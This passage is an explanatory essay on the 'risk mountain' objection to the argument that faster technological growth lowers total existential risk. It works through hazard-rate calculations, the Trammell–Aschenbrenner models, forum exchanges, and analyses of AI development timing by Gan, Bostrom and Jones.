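# The "risk mountain" objection: when a high peak of risk makes accelerated growth worse than stagnation

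## The argument for growing through danger and the objection to it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have always posed some risk of one. Human activity has also posed a risk since the first atomic bomb, and the technologies that people worry about most (nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence) come from the same process of invention that makes societies rich. Some growth economists have therefore asked whether humanity would be more likely to survive if technology advanced faster, more slowly or not at all.

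Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued in *Securing posterity* (2020), an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, that the better response to danger may be to speed growth up rather than slow it down. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet concerned enough about safety. On this view, growth leads out of that period, so faster growth shortens it. The "risk mountain" objection supposes instead that the danger is still low today and that most of it lies ahead. If so, growth carries humanity into the danger, and stagnation might be wiser.

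### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

Both positions depend on how risk adds up over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later paper that turns the argument into formal models, starts from the hazard rate δ, the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. The area under the curve of δ over time is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−X).

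Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year for a century. The cumulative risk is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the survival probability is e^(−1), or about 37%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. (It is less than 100% because a catastrophe can happen in year 80 only if the world survived the first 79 years.) Nine more centuries at the same rate bring the cumulative risk to 10 and the survival probability down to about 1 in 22,000. Any constant hazard rate, however small, eventually brings the survival probability toward zero, because the cumulative risk is the area under the hazard curve, and the area under a flat line grows without limit. A civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the total area is finite, which, roughly speaking, requires the hazard rate to keep falling toward zero.

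The hazard rate here covers only human-caused catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude natural ones, citing an estimate that they pose a risk to human survival of less than 1 in 870,000 per year.

The danger can be state risk, which accumulates for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, or transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Nuclear weapons have carried both. Before the first test in New Mexico, some of the physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead, and that transition risk ended with the test. The state risk that someone starts a nuclear war has continued every year since.

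In their simplest model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe technology by a single level, A. Each level has good and bad sides. For example, a widespread ability to engineer pathogens may come with quick ways of detecting new diseases and developing vaccines. Growth is the speed at which A rises, and baseline growth is the speed at which it would rise if nobody sped it up or slowed it down.

### The 2020 essay

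Aschenbrenner developed the argument as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supervised by the economist Philip Trammell. He posted a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2020 essay makes the same argument without the mathematics.

The argument begins with people who see the danger and would like growth to stop. Aschenbrenner agrees that growth has raised existential risk over the past centuries, but stopping it would not remove the weapons. Humanity "would simply stagnate at this high level of risk", and a nuclear war or an environmental disaster would eventually destroy it. This is the flat line from the calculation above, and the area under it keeps growing.

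Growth can eventually reduce risk because richer people will give up more consumption for safety, though the economic model behind this claim has its own problems. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so at first risk grows with the economy. As the society gets richer, it shifts a growing share of its resources into safety, and risk begins to fall, eventually exponentially toward zero. The hazard rate therefore follows an upside-down U over time. This is called the "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the environmental Kuznets curve, which has a similar shape for pollution. Aschenbrenner marks "where we might be right now" with a dot on the curve, at a point where risk is still growing.

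Aschenbrenner then compares two such curves, one for an economy on its ordinary path and one for an economy that grows faster. The faster economy reaches the dangerous levels earlier, so for a while its risk is higher. Even a few hundred years later, someone looking at the record might conclude that the critics of growth had been right. But the faster economy's risk also falls earlier, and the area under its curve is smaller. Aschenbrenner likens humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean. If it stays put, a wave will eventually capsize it, so it should head for the far shore as fast as it can.

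A reviewer of the paper, in *Book Review*, illustrated the trade with rough figures. A society facing a 0.2% annual chance of nuclear war accepts a 0.8% chance for a short period because it will then drop to 0.05%, or even to zero. The reviewer gives no durations, so suppose that the dangerous period lasts 50 years, the annual risk then falls to 0.05%, and nuclear war is the existential catastrophe. By the end of the dangerous period, the growing society has run a cumulative risk of 0.4, a 33% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.1, or about 10%, for the stagnant society. The two cumulative risks are equal 250 years after the start of the period. After a thousand years, the growing society has a 42% chance of having survived, compared with 14% for the stagnant one.

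Aschenbrenner does not claim that this outcome is inevitable. It depends largely on what Aschenbrenner calls the fragility of humanity, meaning how well safety spending offsets the dangers that consumption creates. If humanity is hardly fragile, a little spending keeps it safe and growth lowers risk from the beginning. If it is extremely fragile, no amount of spending is enough and catastrophe is certain in the long run. The inverted U arises between these extremes. Since nothing anyone does would matter in the extremely fragile case, Aschenbrenner advises acting as though we live in one of the others. The essay also notes that one could instead model the risk as coming from technological development itself (transition risk), a caveat that turned out to be important.

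### "Climbing the risk mountain"

The objection comes from a short exchange about the essay in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. A commenter asked what would follow if the dot belonged further to the left, and thought it was then "not so clear that we want to speed through".

The reply, apparently from a second commenter, restated the argument about areas and then added a doubt: it "probably breaks down if the peak is high enough". This person had in mind the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. The reply also questioned Aschenbrenner's advice about the extremely fragile world. Perhaps one could flatten the curve by putting a larger share of resources into safety while growth carried on as before. Most people concerned about existential risk were doing roughly that, the reply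 went on, and were not trying to slow growth down. (That has since become less true. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, open with the calls to pause AI development.)

The first commenter answered that the reply had made the wrong comparison. Aschenbrenner's graph compares faster growth with baseline growth, but the commenter was worried about a world in which "we're currently at a low level of risk" and ordinary growth already means "climbing the risk mountain" before reaching the safer ground beyond. If the peak is very high relative to the current level of risk, the commenter argued, it is unclear whether continued or accelerated growth is best, and "stagnation might be better".

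Let δ0 be the present hazard rate, at the foot of the mountain, and δ1 the hazard rate on the far side. The crossing risk, M, is the hazard rate added up over the whole crossing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that δ0 is 0.01% a year and the crossing takes 50 years at an average of 2% a year. Then M is 1, and humanity has a 63% chance of dying out during the crossing, compared with about 1% over a century at the foot.

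On these numbers, risk is low today but would rise to a peak before further growth made us safer. Aschenbrenner's case against stagnation relies on the premise that the present is already dangerous. He writes that stopping would leave us "stuck at an elevated level of risk". That premise fails if we are still at an early, low-risk point on the curve. A weaker argument against stagnation remains: the commenter describes current risk as "low", not zero, and even a low hazard rate adds up over a long enough period.

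Others had raised a similar worry before the essay came out. In a comment on the 2019 draft, a forum user called riceissa asked why the model held the hazard rate steady if growth halted for a thousand years, when the rate should surely drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. Trammell replied in May 2020 that it is easy to confuse the current hazard rate with the risk over the coming century. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of nearly 20% for the century rests mostly on developments that Ord expects later in it. If the current rate is only 1% per century, Trammell suggested, and comes mostly from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, then halting growth might lower it to 0.8%. It would be a mistake to think of the change as a fall from 20% to 1%.

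Trammell meant this as a point against expecting much relief from a halt, and it is correct about the hazard rate at this moment. But it also describes a risk mountain with humanity near the bottom, since risk is about 1% per century today and most of the century's danger is still to come. A society that stopped there would barely lower its present hazard rate, but it would avoid the higher risk ahead. riceissa had come close to making this point a few days earlier by saying that a halt now would be less worrying than a halt after some dangerous technology had arrived. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached a similar view about AI. Delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined. Delay tends to raise total risk if the risk from AI is comparatively low, because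 such a system could also protect humanity from the other risks.

### Three comparisons in one objection

The commenter was right that Aschenbrenner's graph is about something else. But the commenter's own conclusion contrasted "continued (or accelerated)" growth with stagnation, as if any argument against either kind of growth applied to both.

Aschenbrenner's essay has the same slip in the opposite direction. He writes that faster growth gets us through the time of perils more quickly, then begins the next sentence with "Indeed" and calls stagnation the most dangerous choice of all, though the graph has no curve for stagnation. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay in a post titled *Stagnation is the real risk*, but the passage it excerpted was about accelerated growth. The comparisons should be considered separately because their answers differ.

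One comparison sets accelerated growth against baseline growth. Both societies cross the mountain, meeting the same technologies in the same order but at different speeds. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, an acceleration brings everything forward equally, including both vaccines and the tools for making pathogens. They accept that encouraging vaccines and discouraging pathogen tools may well do more for safety than any change in overall speed. Flattening the curve, as the reply on the forum proposed, may do so too. But both approaches change the mountain, so their effects can't be assessed by comparing speeds over a fixed one. The position of the dot does not obviously matter to this comparison, since neither society can stay there.

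The commenter actually compared growth with stagnation. One society crosses the mountain and faces M, plus whatever risk remains on the far side. The other stays at one level of technology permanently and keeps facing δ0, or somewhat less if part of today's hazard comes from research under way. Which does better depends on how low δ0 is and how far ahead one looks. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) complain that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If δ0 were exactly zero, the objection would hold as long as crossing carried any risk. The commenter assumed a low δ0 rather than zero, so the two risks still have to be compared.

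Another comparison is between growing now and growing after a pause, during which technology stays at one level for a limited time. Both societies eventually cross the mountain, but the one that waits spends extra years at its foot. The benefit of waiting depends on what people do with those years and whether the mountain is any lower when they start to climb. McAleese argues for this kind of delay to give researchers more time to work out how to make such a system safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a much shorter pause, in which science stops for a single year. When the model includes a yearly chance of extinction from engineered pandemics, continuing science as usual does some expected harm, because it brings the dangerous period closer. This harm grows with the yearly chance of extinction and with the value of the future that extinction would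 destroy.

Defenders of growth often treat a pause as stagnation. The abstract of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft warns that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity", but this claim about pausing needs its own support. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's enthusiastic account of the December 2025 revision, goes further. It argues that freezing progress while danger exists guarantees eventual catastrophe, and concludes directly from this that a "technological pause" is futile. But catastrophe is guaranteed only if the freeze never ends. A ten-year pause adds 0.001 to the cumulative risk at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, and 0.1 at 1% a year.

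## Why faster growth lowers total risk when danger depends on the level of technology

Aschenbrenner's graph compared faster growth with baseline growth, which is the easiest of the three comparisons to settle. Trammell and Aschenbrenner settle it early in their December 2024 draft, using a model with no economy, only a technology level, a hazard rate at each level, and a speed at which technology advances. In this model, speeding up cannot lower a society's chance of surviving in the long run. A higher peak of risk makes speeding up more valuable, which is the opposite of the guess in the forum reply.

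### Counting risk by level instead of by year

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the technology level A and is above zero at every level. They also assume that A rises continuously and without limit, so society passes through every level exactly once unless it collapses. The function δ(A) can otherwise have almost any shape, including a mountain of any height.

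Cumulative risk X is the area under the hazard curve over time, but one can add up the same area level by level. Write Ȧ for the speed of growth, in technology levels per year. Society takes dA/Ȧ years to cross a small stretch of technology dA, and the risk it runs there is the hazard rate multiplied by that time. Adding up all the stretches gives

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

The first integral is over time, and the second is over technology, from today's level upward. In the second integral, Ȧ is the speed at which society passes level A.

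This change of variables is useful because it leaves speed in only one place, the divisor Ȧ. A fast society and a slow one pass through the same technology levels and face the same δ(A) at each, but Ȧ is larger for the fast one. Doubling the speed through a range of technologies halves the risk from that range and doesn't change the risk from other ranges. On a graph of δ against time, faster growth makes the mountain narrower without changing its height.

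That last point puzzled riceissa in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. riceissa expected faster growth to squeeze the hazard curve sideways and also stretch it upward, leaving the area under it about the same. riceissa compared this to asking whether it is better to walk or run a fixed distance in the rain. In ordinary rain the runner stays drier, because water falls on both people for every second they are outside. riceissa also imagined raindrops hanging motionless in the air, in which case the walker and the runner would hit the same number of them. The formula above is like the ordinary rain, because the danger at each moment depends on the level of technology. If the danger comes from the act of advancing, as with the motionless drops, the result no longer follows.

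In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the same accounting to frontier AI. Gan's technology scale runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan splits the hazard into state risk and a transition risk that is fixed for each unit of capability gained. Slower development raises state risk without changing transition risk. Gan therefore proves that if safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to a smaller constant share of a lab's computing power raises total risk.

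Gan also calculates this for a scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as judgments rather than estimates. One rule cuts the share of computing power that goes to capability research, and another makes the lab do its research with models that are 21 months out of date. Each delays development by up to a year. If safety research is useless, the first rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the second by 16.8. The second raises it more because it slows development most near the end, when each month is most dangerous.

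### Ten steps over the peak

Suppose the mountain consists of ten technology steps, each with a hazard rate of 5% a year, and risk is negligible before and after them. A society that takes one step a year spends ten years on the mountain. Its crossing risk M is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of catastrophe. At two steps a year, it spends five years there, M is 0.25, and the chance falls to 22%.

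If the peak doubles to 10% a year, the cumulative risk M is 1 at the slower speed and 0.5 at the faster one, so the same acceleration lowers it by 0.5 instead of 0.25. The table also includes a much higher peak.

| Hazard rate on the mountain | M at one step a year | M at two steps a year | Chance of surviving at one step a year | Chance of surviving at two steps a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 61% | 78% |
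| 10% a year | 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 61% |
| 50% a year | 5 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 8% |

Doubling the speed always halves M, so the reduction in M grows in proportion to the peak. The chance of survival rises by a factor of about 1.3 in the first row, 1.6 in the second and 12 in the third. In percentage points, the gain is 17 in the first row and 24 in the second, but only about 7 in the third, because a society facing that much risk will probably die at either speed. The gain in points is largest when M at the slower speed is about 1.4. It shrinks as M rises further, but stays positive however high the peak is.

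So the objection in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* fails as an argument against acceleration, at least where all the danger is state risk. If a society is going to pass through the peak of risk anyway, a very high peak is a reason to spend less time there.

The commenter's premise that we now stand at the foot affects only the size of the gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a brief burst of growth at m times the usual speed lowers cumulative risk by δ(m − 1) for each year it lasts, where δ is the hazard rate at the level of technology society is passing through. Doubling the speed for a year on the 5% mountain therefore lowers cumulative risk by 0.05. Doubling it for a year at the foot, where the hazard rate is, say, 0.01%, lowers it by 0.0001. If a society speeds up at the foot and returns to its usual pace before the climb begins, it reaches the mountain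 earlier but crosses it exactly as it would have done, so it avoids only the small risk from the time it saved at the foot.

Even if the hazard rate starts out rising more steeply, a general acceleration of growth today lowers total risk only slightly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a sudden ten-year leap forward from a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year, rising by 2% a year. The leap skips ten years of the hazard curve, which reduces cumulative risk by the area under that part of the curve, about 0.011. The chance of long-term survival rises from roughly 65% to 65.7%. (The 65% comes from a later version of their model, which includes safety policy, but the leap works the same way there.) Acceleration has a large effect on survival only if it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology.

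As Ȧ goes to infinity, the risk from the levels crossed goes to zero, so the formula implies that the safest way over the mountain is to cross it instantly. riceissa had noticed this implication in the 2019 model, which seemed to imply that a society leaping straight to "the end of growth" would almost certainly never go extinct, but riceissa's intuition was that such a leap would be very risky. This is a fair objection to the assumption that discovery itself is harmless, and it is stronger for sudden changes in speed than for modest ones.

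### Booms, short windows and risk that never falls

"Acceleration" here means that a society moves faster through some range of technology levels and then continues at the usual speed from the level it has reached, so it stays permanently ahead of its old schedule. A boom followed by a return to the old path is not acceleration in this sense, and it can raise total risk.

Suppose a society at the foot of the mountain, where the hazard rate is 0.01% a year, is three years away from a technology with a hazard rate of 5% a year. A crash programme delivers the technology today, but research then stalls for three years, until the old schedule catches up. The society spends those three years at 5% instead of 0.01%, which adds about 0.15 to its cumulative risk. The change of variables still holds, because the society moved quickly through the safe levels and then stayed longer at a dangerous one.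 Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this kind of shock as a temporary change in the level of technology. Its effect per year is the hazard rate at the level society visits minus the hazard rate at the level where it would otherwise have been. The boom would have lowered risk if it had started near the end of the dangerous stretch and briefly moved society to a safer level.

Gan's AI scenario contains the mirror image, a pause followed by catching up. Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing, and that the lab stops all progress for twelve months at the very start. The world's computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the lab resumes with more of it and crosses every later level faster than it would have done. The wait adds 0.028 to cumulative risk, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the faster crossing saves 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage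 points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises it, because the lab is then waiting beside a more dangerous model. So "slower is riskier" is true of each level of technology taken separately, and a policy that slows society at one level may speed it up at others. (Gan's figure also assumes that moving fast adds no danger of its own, which the rush after a pause would put to the test.)

Another limit is that faster growth can raise the risk over a short period even when it lowers the total. Suppose ten nearly safe steps, with a risk of 0.01% a year, come before the ten dangerous ones, and all later steps are safe. After ten years, a society taking one step a year has just reached the dangerous steps, and its chance of having suffered a catastrophe is 0.1%. A society taking two steps a year has already passed them, and its chance is 22%. The two chances are equal after fifteen years,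 and by year twenty the slower society's has risen to 39%, while the faster society's is still 22%.

riceissa saw this pattern in one of the graphs in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, where the chance of extinction over the first hundred years seemed to go up with acceleration. Since people who worry about AI tend to think in terms of the next 20 to 100 years, riceissa asked why the graphs ran for centuries. Another commenter replied that other parameter values could shrink the whole curve to decades, but agreed that AI was a problem for the argument: if it arrives in the next 50 to 100 years and settles humanity's fate, "the long-term benefits never materialise". In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the effect under the heading "Illusion of risky growth?" and noted that concern for the short term can motivate slowing technology down. "Illusion" is too strong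 a word, since the early rise in risk is real. It matters to anyone who cares about the people alive during those years, though it outweighs the later saving only for someone who stops counting early.

Both examples assumed that technology eventually becomes safe. Suppose instead that the hazard rate stays at 5% a year forever after the tenth step. Cumulative risk is then infinite, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Doubling the speed through the first ten steps removes 0.25 from the cumulative risk, but the total is still infinite. Moving faster may even bring catastrophe sooner, because society spends less time at the safer levels. When discussing their later model, which includes safety policy, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy if catastrophe is certain in the long run.

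A permanent acceleration can even make survival possible where catastrophe would otherwise be certain. Suppose the hazard rate falls as technology advances, with δ = 1/A per year and A starting at 1. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is too slow for the area under the curve to be finite, so catastrophe is certain. If A grows like t², the hazard rate falls like 1/t², the area from year one onward is 1, and the chance of survival is 37%. But this works only because the example assumes that advanced technology is safer, and the bare model gives no reason to expect that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that, on this model alone, people who want to reduce risk would be speeding up progress "on the blind hope" that the trend reverses.

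Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that the argument requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. In their counterexample, the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a second factor, 1/(1 + t)², which represents policies and tools that improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)², the two factors cancel, so the hazard rate stays constant and catastrophe is certain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as treating technology as one-dimensional and studying its speed. Gan's model also lets a lab choose a direction by moving computing power between safety and capability. One can therefore still object to acceleration on the grounds that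 it may speed up dangerous technologies but not protective ones.

### Permanent stagnation and the reset to 1924

In the formula, permanent stagnation means that Ȧ falls to zero. Society never moves past its current level of technology, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that it cannot survive, even if it might have survived by growing. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 revision, they add that the growth rate with the lowest risk is above zero as long as there is any state risk. They go a little further in the revision's abstract, writing that this rate "may easily be high".

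They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. They grant that the hazard rate may have been much lower then, but the survivors would largely have to relive the nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnological hazards of the following century. If that century were repeated enough times, they write, a catastrophe "would presumably be inevitable".

The thought experiment is a good answer to the view that going back to a safer time makes the future safer, because a society that falls back and then grows again crosses the same dangerous levels twice. It is a weaker answer to the forum commenter, who was considering a society that stops at a low level and stays there. A world that stayed at its 1924 level of technology would never reach the nuclear standoffs. It would face only the human-caused hazard of 1924 each year, and the case against stopping there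 assumes that this hazard was above zero.

Even with a hazard above zero, both arguments depend on an unlimited horizon, because only then is catastrophe inevitable. Suppose each replay of the century carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. One reset then adds a single 10% risk. The chance of having survived is 35% after ten replays, or a thousand years, and about half a percent after fifty. Under stagnation with a hazard of 0.01% a year, risk accumulates more slowly still, and the chance of catastrophe reaches one half only after some 6,900 years. Over any finite horizon, stagnation leaves some chance of survival, and that chance may be higher than the chance of surviving the climb.

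## When stopping is safer than crossing the peak

Whether a better chance of survival over a limited period is worth having depends on the goal. Someone might want humanity to be alive in a thousand years, to last forever, to last as long as possible on average, or to enjoy as much welfare as possible, with the near future counting for more. Each goal has its own condition for stopping, so stopping at the same mountain can serve some of these goals but not others.

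Suppose one society stops at the foot of the mountain and faces the present hazard rate δ0 every year from then on. Another starts climbing at once, faces the crossing risk M, and then lives with the far-side hazard rate δ1. All the danger is state risk. In the examples, δ0 is 0.01% a year, which matches the 1% a century that Trammell used as an illustration in 2020. The mountain is the same ten-step one as before, with ten years at 5% a year, so M is 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe while crossing is 39%.

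### Being alive on a given date

If the goal is to survive until a date T years away, stopping is better when

δ0 × T < X(T),

where X(T) is the risk that the growing society has run by then. In the example it runs 0.5 in the first ten years and, if the far side is safe, nothing afterwards. The stagnant society's total creeps up by 0.0001 a year and reaches 0.5 after 5,000 years, roughly the time since the invention of writing. Until then, the society that stopped is more likely to be alive. After a thousand years its chance is 90%, against 61% for the one that climbed.

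For this goal the objection is correct, and a higher peak strengthens it. If the peak doubles to 10% a year, stopping is safer for 10,000 years.

Faster growth weakens the objection. At two steps a year, M falls to 0.25 and stopping is safer for only 2,500 years. The commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted "continued (or accelerated) growth", but accelerated growth is harder to argue against, at least for dates after both the fast and slow climbs are over. If stagnation is safer than the fast climb by such a date, it is also safer than the slow one.

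The result also depends heavily on the present hazard, so the position of the dot on Aschenbrenner's curve matters. Stopping is safer for 500 years if the hazard is 0.1% a year, but for only 50 years if it is 1% a year.

The comparison also depends on the risk that remains after the peak. If that risk is half what the stagnant society faces, the growing society needs about 10,000 years instead of 5,000 to make up for the added risk of crossing, because it closes the gap half as fast. If the remaining risk is no lower than the stagnant society's, the growing society never catches up.

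### Lasting without limit

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the probability that a society survives forever, which is zero for a stagnant society with any δ0 above zero. For a growing society, it is e^(−X), where X is M plus all the risk the society faces after the peak. If X is finite, the growing society has the higher chance of surviving forever.

If the goal is to last forever, the objection fails however high the peak is, provided that the hazard beyond it falls toward zero quickly enough. The growing society then has a 61% chance of lasting forever when M is 0.5 and a 0.7% chance when M is 5, while the stagnant society has no chance. If the hazard instead levels off at any constant rate above zero, neither society can last forever. There is then no reason under this goal to prefer one to the other, because a society that dies out in ten years and one that lasts for ten million count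 as equal failures.

("Lasting forever" here means avoiding a human-caused catastrophe until a natural one eventually arrives.)

Much of the case against stagnation implicitly depends on this goal. 2PM writes that zero growth is "never the safe option once risk is already in the system", which is true over an unlimited future but false over the next thousand years in the example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful in the abstract of their December 2025 revision, which says that below the growth rate that minimises risk, faster technological development involves "no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk". But cumulative risk, as their 2024 draft defines it, covers all of future time, so a society that cares mainly about the next few centuries may well face a tradeoff.

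### Lasting as long as possible on average

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, questioned the paper's unlimited time horizon when Aschenbrenner posted the first draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2019. The paper looked at the chance of surviving indefinitely, Todd wrote, but "don't we care more about something like the expected number of lives?" Humanity might be certain to die out eventually and still survive for tens of millions of years.

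The simplest version of Todd's goal is the longest expected lifespan for civilisation. At a constant hazard δ, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−δt), and the area under that curve, which is the expected lifespan, is 1/δ. A society that stops at the foot therefore lasts 1/δ0 years on average, or 10,000 years in the example. A society that climbs has a chance e^(−M) of reaching the far side, where it can expect another 1/δ1 years. Ignoring the few years it lives during the climb, growth wins if e^(−M)/δ1 is greater than 1/δ0, which means

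M < ln(δ0/δ1).

Crossing is worth it only if the chance of catastrophe during the climb is less than 1 − δ1/δ0, the proportion by which crossing cuts the hazard. For example, a climb with a 39% chance of catastrophe is worth it if the hazard is more than 39% lower on the far side than at the foot.

The amount of risk worth accepting depends on how safe the far side is. The most optimistic assumption is that human-caused danger disappears there and only natural hazards remain, at the rate of one in 870,000 a year that the 2024 draft cites as an upper bound. Then δ0 is 87 times δ1, the threshold for M is about 4.5, and the growing society should accept up to a 99% chance of catastrophe. If the far side is half as dangerous as the foot, the limit is 50%. If it is equally dangerous, the threshold is zero and no climb is worth it for the sake of longevity.

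Stopping is better than crossing only if the whole area of the mountain exceeds the logarithm of δ0/δ1. This makes precise the forum commenter's suggestion that stagnation might be better if the peak was very high "relative to the dot". In the example, the peak is 500 times as dangerous as the foot, but the danger lasts only ten years, so with a far side at the natural rate, crossing raises expected lifespan from 10,000 years to more than 500,000. For stopping to be better, the hazard on the ten steps would have to be about 45% a year, or the foot would have to be some fifty times safer than assumed.

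However, expected lifespan can favour a climb that will probably end in extinction. With M at 4, a society that climbs has a 98% chance of dying out on the way. Its expected lifespan is about 16,000 years, compared with 10,000 for a society that stays put, because the few societies that survive the climb last so long. Someone who found this absurd might value each extra year less the longer a civilisation lasts. If a civilisation's value grows with the square root of its lifespan, the acceptable chance of catastrophe falls from 99% to 89%, and this climb is no longer worth it.

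Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, derives the same condition for the lifespans of people rather than civilisations. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) goes well, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they will live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, or 1 − 40/1,400. If success adds only 20 years to the 40, the limit drops to 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

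The two 90-something figures come from different hazards. On Bostrom's assumptions, an individual has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 250 times the extinction hazard at the foot of the example mountain. The foot therefore isn't safe for individuals, however unlikely extinction may be. This result depends on what the blogger haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today". The calculation leaves out people who would be born into a stagnant world over the next 10,000 years. Bostrom says that the paper leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

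Bostrom's model has the same problem with averages. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a plan certain to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable under the formula. But Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and in later versions of the model extra years have diminishing value.

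Todd asked about lives rather than years, so population size matters too. If twice as many people are alive at any time on the far side, each year there counts double. Crossing would then be justified at up to a 50% chance of catastrophe, even if the far side were exactly as dangerous as the foot. Todd suggested something similar, that a little extra risk might be worth accepting if it allowed more people to live in the meantime.

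### Counting the near future for more

Governments and economists usually give less weight to benefits further in the future. A society with a discount rate of ρ multiplies the value of a year t years from now by e^(−ρt). Under a constant hazard δ, the chance that the year happens is e^(−δt), so the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on this equivalence, starting from the economist Olivier Blanchard's "perpetual youth" model, in which a constant risk of death alone makes a person discount the future exponentially.

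Including the risk of extinction in ρ as well would count it twice. The December 2025 revision, in a sentence that 2PM quotes, calls it "uncontroversial to discount later periods for reasons of uncertainty", but δ already covers the uncertainty about whether humanity will still exist. Here ρ covers the remaining reasons to discount, mainly a preference for having good things sooner. Many philosophers reject that preference when the good things belong to other people.

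If life has quality q0 at the foot, the discounted value of staying there is q0/(ρ + δ0). If it has quality q1 on the far side, the value of climbing is about e^(−M) × q1/(ρ + δ1). Growth wins if the chance of catastrophe is below

1 − (q0/q1) × (ρ + δ1)/(ρ + δ0).

Suppose future welfare is discounted at 1% a year, extinction risk on the far side is at the natural rate, and lives are equally good on both sides. The highest acceptable risk from crossing is then about 1%, compared with 99% if the aim is to maximise expected lifespan. At this discount rate, the entire future is worth only about as much as the next hundred years would be without discounting. A society that stays at the foot has about a 1% chance of dying out in a hundred years, so even a perfectly safe far side would justify a crossing risk of only about 1%.

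The limit rises gradually as the discount rate falls, from about 9% at a rate of 0.1% a year to about 49% at 0.01% and about 90% at 0.001%. Discounting affects Bostrom's version much less, because individual death is already a near-term danger. For the choice between launching at once and never launching, a 3% discount rate lowers Bostrom's limit from 97% to about 44%.

If life is twice as good beyond the peak, the highest risk worth accepting to cross it rises from 1% to about 50%, or roughly a percentage point less after allowing for the ten years the crossing takes. The reason to cross is then mostly the chance of a better life and has little to do with safety.

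Higher incomes would not easily make life twice as good, however. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society that can use AI to grow by 10% a year, but with a 1% annual chance of extinction. How long it should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption, the society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If the benefit levels off faster (a risk aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. At a 2% annual chance of extinction, it should not start in either case.

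Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. On that calibration, doubling the quality of life in the logarithmic case takes about 400 times today's consumption. In the other case doubling is impossible, because even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. Putting that improvement into the formula above gives a limit of about 15%, not 50%. Jones finds one big exception, which is that large risks can be worth taking again if the new technology also makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

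The quality of life in a society that stops before the peak matters just as much, and such a society might not stay as pleasant as it is today.

### Why the goal matters more than the mountain

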